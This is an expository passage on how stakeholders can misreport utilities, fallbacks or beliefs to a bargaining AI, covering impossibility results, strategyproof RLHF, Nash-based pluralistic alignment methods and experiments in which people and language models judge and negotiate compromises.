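The analysis so far assumes that people report honestly, but bargaining gives them reasons not to. The simplest lie is about the fallback. In the river example, a fallback of 4 for the upstream country moved the Nash outcome from (6, 6) to (8, 4), and a false claim of 4 has the same effect if the solver accepts it. If both countries claim 4, the outcome returns to (6, 6). If both claim 7, no policy satisfies both, so the talks fail and each gets nothing.

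Other people's forecasters can check a stakeholder's claim about its fallback, because that is a claim about the world, but only the stakeholder knows its own utility function. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, studied two cautious people who divide a single good under the Nash rule. Everybody knows that both want more of the good, so they can lie only about their attitude to risk. According to the explanation of this result in Gómez (2003), *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, each does best by claiming to be as indifferent to risk as the rules allow, whatever the other claims, and they end up with half each.

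In the tariff negotiation with the European Union, the candidate country can raise the tariff from one third to one half by hiding its caution. Gómez also considers the case where people may claim to enjoy risk, and a coin toss decides who gets everything if their claims make a gamble look better than compromise. In his example, which has the same mathematics as the tariff negotiation, allowing such claims makes any result between a quarter and a half possible, and whoever commits to a claim first can choose the result.

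With an AI, this lie could backfire. A solver that treats the candidate as indifferent to risk ranks a certain tariff of one half equal to a coin toss between 0 and 1. The candidate actually values the first at 0.71 and the second at 0.5, while the honest outcome was worth 0.58 to it. A stakeholder that misstates its utility function to get a better bargain can therefore end up worse off than if it had been honest, because the AI acts on the false function.

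Lying does not always ruin the outcome. When there are several goods, people can also misstate which ones they prefer. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, proved that under rules including Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's, such lying can lead to the division that the two bargainers would reach if they had equal incomes and traded at market prices according to their true preferences.

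### What no procedure can do

Perhaps a cleverer procedure would make honesty pay. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that there is a limit to this even in a very simple negotiation, where one person may sell one object to another for money. For a case closer to AI, imagine that one company would pay another to close a competing project. Each knows what the closure is worth or costs to itself, and sees the other's figure as a random draw from some range. The two draws are independent, the ranges overlap, and every value in each range is possible. No procedure can then meet all these conditions:

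1. Reporting honestly is each side's best response to honesty.
2. Neither side, knowing its own figure, expects to lose by taking part.
3. The project closes exactly when closing it is worth more to the buyer than it costs the seller.
4. No outsider puts in money.

Suppose both figures are equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100 million. An outsider would have to add about $17 million to make honest and efficient trade possible. Without a subsidy, the most valuable procedure closes the project only when the buyer's figure exceeds the seller's by at least $25 million. This rule loses 44% of the worthwhile deals, but they are the smallest ones and account for only 16% of the possible gains.

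Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had already found a game that does this well. Both sides name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average. If the closure costs the seller 40 and is worth 60 to the buyer, the seller does best to ask for about 52 and the buyer to offer about 48. The offer is below the asking price, so they don't trade, and they miss a combined gain of 20.

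Dropping the first condition doesn't help, because for any game in which people lie, a designer can build a program that takes honest reports and submits each person's best lie for them. The outcome is the same, and nobody has a reason to lie to the program. Economists call this the revelation principle.

The theorem has exceptions. If the seller's figure can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, with equal chances, then "trade at 2 if both are willing" meets every condition. Subsidies can also work in theory, but Parco and Murphy (2012), in *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, found that people kept shading their bids even when a bonus for reaching a deal was large enough to make truthful bids the best strategy.

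### Does it pay to lie about beliefs?

Alice cares about cake rather than the control weight itself, so a weight that follows likelihoods does not necessarily reward her for honest forecasting. It would if she wanted to maximise the expected logarithm of her weight relative to Bob's, because she would then do best by reporting exactly what she believes.

The table shows what happens when the robot starts with equal weights and either person may report a 50% chance of red instead of their true belief. The last two columns use their true beliefs.

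| Alice reports | Bob reports | If red | If green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | all to Alice | all to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| 50% | 10% | all to Alice | half each | 29 | 18 |
| 90% | 50% | half each | all to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| 50% | 50% | half each | half each | 20 | 20 |

Alice gains 2 by lying, and Bob loses 9. Any report from just above 20% to just below 55% would work equally well. Her honest report gives her more weight after a red reading than she needs to get the whole cake. The lie moves some of that extra weight to the green reading, where she would otherwise get nothing. Lying is better for each of them whatever the other does, but if both lie, they lose the bet that made the scheme attractive.

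The result holds even if the starting weights aren't fixed in advance. If the solver instead applies the Nash rule to the reports, with a fallback of zero, Alice's lie produces a lottery between the first two rows of the table, worth 28.5 to her and 20.25 to Bob.

Critch foresaw that stakeholders might misreport their beliefs, for instance to exaggerate how much the AI's decisions affect them. Lying can hurt a stakeholder when the AI also uses the reported beliefs to decide how to serve that stakeholder. If the downstream country misstates the chance of a dry summer, the AI may release water that the country needs. But a country can misreport how much snow it expects, which matters only for the bet, and still report truthfully what the snow means for the summer.

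Paying forecasters for accuracy doesn't fully remove the incentive to misreport, because the payment has to outweigh what they gain from swaying the decision. Hardly any payment would be large enough for a stakeholder in a superintelligent AI. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) analyses the same conflict in an AI agent that is scored on the accuracy of its stated confidence, which also determines whether it may act alone.

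### Lawyers and lie detectors

Vanessa Kosoy suggested AI lawyers for her two-stage scheme. Each lawyer would learn its user's real wishes and then submit whatever served that user best. Users would have no reason to lie to their lawyers, and skilled liars would have no advantage. She accepted that the result would fall short of the optimal bargain.

Wei Dai replied in the same online discussion that the lawyers would inherit their clients' reasons to lie. In Kosoy's scheme everyone dies if the bargaining fails, so a lawyer can rule out a tolerable future by claiming that it is worse than death, which leaves the futures its client likes more. Lawyers would keep doing this until the risk of leaving nothing to agree on offset the benefit, so Dai concluded that the chance of everyone dying could not be zero.

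A small game shows how large that chance might be. One future is worth 8 to the first client and 3 to the second, and another has these values reversed. The AI tosses a coin to choose between the futures that both lawyers accept, so honest lawyers get 5.5 each. A lawyer who lies by rejecting the other side's favourite gets 8 if the other is honest, but if both lie, everyone dies, which is worth 0. In the symmetric equilibrium, each lawyer lies 45% of the time, and everyone dies with a probability of 21%. Dai added that a milder fallback would encourage more lying, and this holds in the game. If failure is worth 2 to each client, each lawyer lies 71% of the time and the talks fail about half the time.

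The game also has equilibria in which only one lawyer lies and nobody dies, so Dai's conclusion is too strong as a general rule. But the lawyers would need another negotiation to settle which of them gives in. An AI lawyer takes its client's honest report and tells the lie that serves the client best, so by the revelation principle, Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit applies to negotiations between lawyers just as it does to negotiations between their clients. Lawyers can still make bargaining fairer between good and bad negotiators.

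Kosoy agreed that the lawyers were not very satisfactory and listed other ideas. Weaker AI might help build perfect lie detectors, though she wasn't sure these could detect self-deception. Weaker AI might also copy users' minds into a computer for the main AI to inspect. The main AI could learn from records people left before they had any reason to mislead it, if these contain enough information. It could also start with assumptions about human values that rule out the most blatant lies.

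Lie detectors and copied minds work better for people than for states, because a government can send a negotiator who sincerely believes false figures. Old records work well for states, because decades of budgets and treaties show what a country was willing to fund or commit to. By contrast, the Open Agency Architecture's elicitors ask stakeholders what they want when the answer matters most.

### Making lies expensive

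Kosoy's last hope was a clever procedure, but she noted that most known ones depend on money. Allan Gibbard proved in 1978 how limited the options are without it. If people may have any preferences and nobody needs to guess what others will report, the procedure must be a lottery over rules that either choose between two fixed outcomes or let a single person choose. The random dictator is such a lottery, and it gives people no reason to lie. But davidad uses it only as a disagreement point, and the Nash bargain that follows restores the incentive to lie.

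Fickinger and colleagues applied Gibbard's theorem to their robot that learns by watching several people act, a setting they call a *multi-principal assistance game*. They wrote a program that quickly finds the most misleading behaviour for a given person. This behaviour typically exaggerates how much the person likes or dislikes something. In their first test, on a simulated grid, a person did best by behaving honestly when the other person had similar tastes, but not when the other person wanted something different.

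Fickinger and colleagues give the real example of Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 that learned from its conversations. In less than a day, pranksters taught it to make racist comments. The researchers think this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where a racist message has consequences for whoever sends it.

One proposed remedy is for the robot to learn people's preferences from actions that also affect them personally. If each action is worth a whole number of points from 0 to M to a person, someone who cares more than M times as much about their own actions as about the robot's never gains by misleading it. A smaller personal stake also helps. When three people vote on three options, a third of all possible preferences give someone a reason to vote tactically. This falls to a ninth if voters also receive what they vote for and care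 about it as much as about the group's result.

Even when people choose honestly, their choices can reveal too little to identify the option with the highest total value. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The second option has the highest total, but neither person would choose it. Fickinger and colleagues therefore have the robot reward each choice only the first time a person makes it, so that people choose the options in order of preference and reveal a full ranking.

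This remedy is weakest for a superintelligent AI. It requires people to care more about what they do during training than about what the machine does afterwards, and they would probably care more about the latter if the machine might control most of the future. The remedy could work for household robots, or for a dam controller whose operators have to live with the water levels they choose while it learns.

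Recent work has moved to language models, which companies train on people's judgements of which answer is better. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that these people can act strategically once they understand how the system combines their judgements. A bargaining solver that rival states can inspect and trust would be open to the same kind of manipulation.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proved that a single strategic person can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, this person disagrees with everyone else and gains influence by claiming a strong preference about something that nobody, including the liar, cares about. They also proved that with k people, any method that never rewards lying can achieve at most 1/k of the best possible total welfare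 in the worst case. That limit is half for two countries and almost nothing for a billion users. These worst cases are extreme. In one, for example, a dictator wants the opposite of what everyone else wants.

*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, lists several attempts to get honest reports from groups in conflict. One, by Hao and Duan, gives more weight over time to whoever proves most accurate, much as Critch's rule does. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that this method assumes people want to influence the machine's estimates, when they care about how the machine will behave. Alice's lie about the cake also works because she cares about how the machine will behave.

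Kleine Buening and colleagues' own method takes medians and tolerates a small incentive to lie. Suppose three towns want a reservoir at 40, 50 and 60 metres. An AI that averages their requests sets it at 50, and the third town can get its 60 by asking for 90. The median stays at 50 however much that town exaggerates. The method estimates how much each person values each feature of the outcome, takes the median for every feature, and chooses a policy cautiously to allow for errors in the estimates. As the number of people and judgements grows, the incentive to lie shrinks and the policy approaches the best one. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) also studies random dictatorship and rules that settle one issue at a time.

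The guarantee for medians holds only if the AI can set each feature independently. It can't do this with dams, because water the upstream country releases for electricity in winter isn't available for the farms in summer.

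## Bargaining rules tried on people and on language models

Few stakeholders will ever read Nash's axioms, but they would have to live with the compromises his rule selects. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people find those compromises reasonable. They asked adults in the United States to imagine that a health department wanted their opinion on three proposals, each affecting three groups of equal size. Participants chose the "best compromise". In one question, the proposals would lower the average cost of a medical visit:

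| Proposal | Group 1 saves | Group 2 saves | Group 3 saves | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Proposal two has the highest utilitarian sum, and proposal three has the highest Nash product. Other versions of the question replaced dollars with waiting days, travel time or years of life. Some participants saw a bar chart whose area showed the total, some saw a three-dimensional chart whose volume showed the product, and others saw both charts or neither. Each version had 102 participants. They gave 216 answers to questions where the two rules disagreed and 132 to questions where they agreed.

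| Charts shown | Chose the Nash option | Chose the largest total | Chose the remaining option | Chose the option both rules favoured, when they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 15% | 64% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 16% | 76% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% | 29% | 42% |

People chose the Nash option most often when they saw the chart that was supposed to favour the total. Without charts, even when both rules favoured the same proposal, only 42% of people chose it, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

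These questions used only the numbers 1, 51 and 101. With those numbers, the two rules can clearly disagree only when one proposal gives every group 51 and another gives two groups 101 and the third group 1. The percentages therefore describe people's reaction to a single trade-off, in which a rule that maximises the smallest gain would also choose 51 for everyone. But Moore and colleagues found the same trend with random numbers from 1 to 101. They also report that people preferred the Nash option to the one with the largest minimum, and to the options chosen by a utilitarian sum with an inequality penalty of any size. In the only earlier experiment they found on the two rules, Ken Binmore and colleagues also found it harder to push people towards the utilitarian answer than towards the Nash one.

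The result is more impressive because the outcomes in each question had the same unit for all three groups, so the gains could meaningfully be added, and people still rejected the larger total. However, the result supports the Nash rule with a particular fallback, since the products count gains from roughly no improvement. If gains are counted from a fallback $100 worse for every group, proposal two scores 101 × 201 × 201, or about 4.1 million, and proposal three scores 151³, or about 3.4 million, so the Nash rule would choose the proposal that most people rejected. The participants were also judging other people's gains, with every outcome certain and nothing of their own at stake.

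The two rules often agree. Moore and colleagues found that they gave different answers in 17% of randomly generated problems, but in only 89 of 12,600 cases from the Moral Machine, a large survey about driverless cars, and 1,521 of 98,694 cases from a collection of moral dilemmas. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of games for testing the safety of language models, reports results only for the largest total because its welfare measures mostly agree. One exception is Chicken, where cooperation can have the same total as an outcome in which one player gives way, but a higher Nash product. A powerful AI would search through many more policies than these datasets contain, including very lopsided ones, so the rules might disagree more often on those policies.

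### Language models as judges and negotiators

Moore and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, with written descriptions of the calculations instead of charts. It chose the Nash option even more often than people did. But some questions used the numbers 1, 51 and 101 and had an answer that both rules agreed on. GPT-4 chose that answer more often than chance only when the prompt described the Nash product. With random numbers, it did better than chance under every prompt. Smaller models' choices were closer to chance.

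By contrast, *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) found that every model tested usually maximised the total when asked for an allocation of goods "acceptable by all". Asking for fairness changed the allocations, but they still seldom matched people's preferences. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Still, designers who let a language model decide what counts as a fair compromise would be relying heavily on the wording of a prompt.

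Training models on human negotiations may not make them better at bargaining. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) argues that people anchor on the first offer, fear losses and settle too early, and that models trained on their conversations reproduce these habits.

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) tested negotiation more directly. One language model played three representatives, each told to get the most for its own group. One representative requested a plan, another made a single offer, and all three voted. In 60 games with Qwen3-Next-80B, a single no vote gave every group its fallback payoff.

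Two of the four plans benefited everyone, so a proposer choosing at random would have offered one of them half the time. The model offered one in 6 of the 60 games. When Ali also showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31. The voters approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and on each of the other 83, the representative whose group would lose voted no.

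This supports giving the search for agreements to a separate solver, as the Open Agency Architecture does, because the useful information was a simple count that software can compute. An earlier study by Ali, with GPT-4.1, is also relevant to the architecture's final vote. Majority rule passed 15 of 24 offers, all at one group's expense, while unanimity passed only two, both of which helped everyone. These games had three groups, undisputed payoffs and, in the Qwen version, four known plans.

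### Training on several groups' preferences

Companies commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. A single reward model can hide disagreement. Suppose half the people rank three answers A, B, C, and the other half rank them C, B, A. Their pooled comparisons split evenly on every pair, so nothing identifies B as the compromise.

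Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, keep the groups separate until an explicit rule combines them. Their Nash method works as follows:

1. **Collect comparisons.** Each record contains a prompt, two answers, the preferred answer and the party that preferred it. A party can be one person or a whole group.
2. **Fit a reward for each party.** The probability that party m prefers answer a to answer b is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(Rₘ(a) − Rₘ(b))), so a reward gap of 1 means choosing the better answer 73% of the time. The parties share a small set of features that the method learns from everybody's data, but each party weights them differently.
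3. **Set the zero point.** The method adds a constant, C₀, to every reward, large enough to keep all the values positive.
4. **Allow for error.** Around each party's estimated reward function, the method draws a set of others that the data do not rule out.
5. **Maximise the product.** It scores each policy by the geometric mean of the parties' expected rewards, under the least favourable reward functions in those sets, and picks the policy with the highest score.

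The third step sets the fallback, which is easy to miss. Comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, so C₀ cancels out and no amount of data can determine it. Suppose one answer gives two parties rewards of 1 and −0.8, and another gives each of them 0. If C₀ is 1.1, the second answer wins, with 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 against 2.1 × 0.3 = 0.63. If C₀ is 10, the first answer wins, with 11 × 9.2 = 101.2 against 10 × 10 = 100. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of constant can change the best policy. They also describe a version that subtracts a separate zero point for each party, but someone still has to supply those zero points.

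Adding the same constant, C₀, to everyone's rewards also makes the Nash rule more sensitive to their scale. If one party's annotators choose carelessly, its estimated rewards lie closer together, and after adding C₀ its values hardly vary. Suppose two parties want opposite answers, C₀ is 1.1, and each party's rewards are 0.5 for its preferred answer and −0.5 for the other. Both answers then score 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96. If the second party's rewards shrink to 0.1 and −0.1, the first party's preferred answer wins by 1.6 to 0.72. The second party would lose influence because its annotators picked their preferred answer 55% of the time instead of 73%.

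Zhong and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the method's loss of Nash welfare is at most a constant times

C* × √[(r² + d·r²·log d ÷ M + log(M/δ)) ÷ n].

Here n is the number of comparisons per party, M the number of parties, d the number of original features, r the number of shared ones, and δ the permitted chance of failure. C* is larger when the data contain little information about the answers the best policy would give. Quadrupling the data halves the bound. The resulting policy is also close to Pareto optimal, but the error in that guarantee is M times larger. With many parties, doubling their number therefore requires roughly four times as many comparisons from each to keep the same guarantee. Both results apply only to policies without lotteries.

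In their main simulation, 24 parties in three clusters of eight had to agree on one of nine actions in each of three situations, giving 729 possible policies. Half the parties supplied n comparisons each and half supplied 2n, with n between 150 and 3,000. The researchers repeated each setting 100 times and judged the results by the true rewards, which they had written themselves. At every sample size, their method came closer to the best Nash product than fitting each party separately did. Pooling all the comparisons into one reward model fell far short of the best Nash product, and more data did not close the gap, even when each party counted equally.

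The simulation shows that a single pooled model can fail badly when groups disagree. The researchers didn't train a language model, so the simulation doesn't show that the method would work on one. They also assume that people answer honestly, so *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* lists the method separately from those that treat people's reports as strategic.

### Other uses of the Nash product

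*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes how to use Nash bargaining to train language models, but the bargainers are objectives, which could include accuracy and brevity, instead of people. At each step, the algorithm finds the change to the model that would improve each objective fastest. It then chooses weights so that each objective's weight multiplied by its improvement is about 1. This is the earlier rule that weights are inversely proportional to gains, with leaving the model unchanged as the fallback. The weights change throughout training because the available improvements change, and they don't depend on anyone's forecasts.

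*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) uses the Nash product to write a statement for people who disagree. Each person is represented by their own language model, and a statement's value to them is the probability that their model would write it. The algorithm lists the possible statements, finds the lottery over them with the highest Nash product, and uses that lottery to calculate the probability of each next word.

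Suppose two people want statement X, one wants Y, and nobody values the other statement. If p is the probability of X, the Nash product is p² × (1 − p), which is highest when p is two thirds. Maximising the total would always produce X. The person who wants Y could object that their one-third share of the lottery would guarantee Y a third of the time. Blair and Larson use the fact that no group can make this kind of objection to the Nash lottery. They confirmed it on an artificial example with three choices at each of four steps, or 81 statements. The approach would be hard to scale, since three choices at each of 50 steps would give about 7 × 10²³ statements. When they need a single statement instead of a lottery, they drop the Nash product and maximise the value to the least satisfied person.

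Some researchers use other objectives. Xiong and Singh's *Projection Optimization* (2025) gives each group a target region, for example "at least this helpful and this harmless", and trains a model to get close to all the regions. This requires a common measure of distance but no fallback. *Who Should We Listen to More* (2026) applies a welfare objective earlier, when deciding whose feedback to collect. That decision also affects each group's influence, because a poorly sampled group has a less accurate reward model.

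### Bargaining without utilities

All of these methods need numbers for how much each party values each option. In *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025), mostly at the University of Texas at Austin, study what a mediator can do without those numbers. Their mediator starts from a draft plan and learns only which small change each party would like best. Someone who can't put a number on a plan can often still say which of two plans is better, and the mediator can use enough of these answers to work out the change that person would like best.

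They first prove that knowing only which direction each party wants to move is not enough, in general, to find the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome. Suppose two towns must place a bridge along one kilometre of river. The first wants it at 0 and the second at 1. Each town's loss is the square of its distance from the bridge, and each loses 1 if they fail to agree. Both rules put the bridge at 0.5. If the first town's loss is instead the fourth power of the distance, the Nash rule puts the bridge at about 0.60 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule at about 0.62. But the first town still wants the bridge moved towards 0 from any other point, so the mediator can't tell the two cases apart.

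Adding the two directions together doesn't work either. The towns pull equally hard in opposite directions, so the bridge stays wherever the first draft happened to put it. Gupta and colleagues therefore multiply each party's direction by the distance from the current plan to that party's favourite. Their rule, DiBS, repeats the update

new plan = old plan + step size × Σ (distance to party i's favourite × party i's preferred direction).

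If the draft puts the bridge at 0.9, the first town pulls with a force of 0.9 and the second with 0.1. The bridge moves towards the first town until the forces balance at 0.5.

If each party's cost function is smooth and convex, a resting point exists, and no small change to the plan at that point can benefit every party. Under somewhat stronger assumptions and with suitable step sizes, the process always approaches the set of such points. The result treats identical parties alike. It also stays the same if a party changes its utilities without changing its ranking of plans, so a party gains nothing by exaggerating how much it cares.

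But a party can still lie about its favourite. On a single scale, DiBS always ends at the average of the favourites, so a party can gain by exaggerating, just as a town could when the three reservoir requests were averaged. DiBS also replaces the problem of comparing utilities with one of comparing distances. If a plan sets both a water level and an electricity price, measuring the level in centimetres instead of metres changes whose favourite seems far away. The formula also has no disagreement point, so it doesn't ensure that every party does better than it would without a deal, which is a serious omission for rival states.

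In the first test, ten simulated agents chose positions on a square. They all wanted to be near the centre, close to agents of their own type and away from the other type. DiBS, Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky all produced reasonable arrangements, although the costs were not convex. The researchers then squared one type's costs, keeping their signs. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky arrangements shifted sharply in that type's favour, but the DiBS arrangement stayed balanced.

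The second test divided a shared fund among 5 to 50 stocks on behalf of ten simulated investors, in 100 random scenarios. At every step, the mediator estimated each investor's preferred direction from between 1 and 10,000 comparisons. More comparisons brought the result closer to the one obtained with exact directions, and larger portfolios needed more comparisons. Even with few comparisons, the typical result was closer to the exact-direction result than the starting portfolio was. No human would answer thousands of questions per step, so each stakeholder would need an AI to answer for them.

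### Disagreement about facts

Of these studies, this second test comes closest to having stakeholders with different beliefs. Each investor estimated the stocks' returns and risks from a different period, ranging from the last five days to the last eight years, so they disagreed about the same stocks. The mediator used each investor's own estimates to judge what would serve that investor. But it divided the fund only once. There were no later prices to show whose estimates were better, so no investor gained or lost influence.

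Critch and Russell's theorem concerns what happens after such evidence arrives. Nobody seems to have published another experiment on shifting control weights since Desai, Critch and Russell ran one in a simulated grid in 2018.

The fund could be turned into an experiment. Suppose it maximises a weighted sum of two investors' expected utilities, starting from equal weights. One expects a stock to return 2% next month and the other expects 0%, and both use a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If the stock returns 4%, the first investor had assigned that result about 1.45 times the probability density that the second had, so the first investor's weight rises to 0.59 and the second's falls to 0.41. Repeating this every month with real people would show whether investors who keep losing influence stay in the fund. Neither the theorem nor a simulated grid can show this.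 In a cheaper experiment, researchers could use Moore and colleagues' method and ask people to choose between an even split and Alice and Bob's bet, once before they see the colour of the cake and again afterwards.
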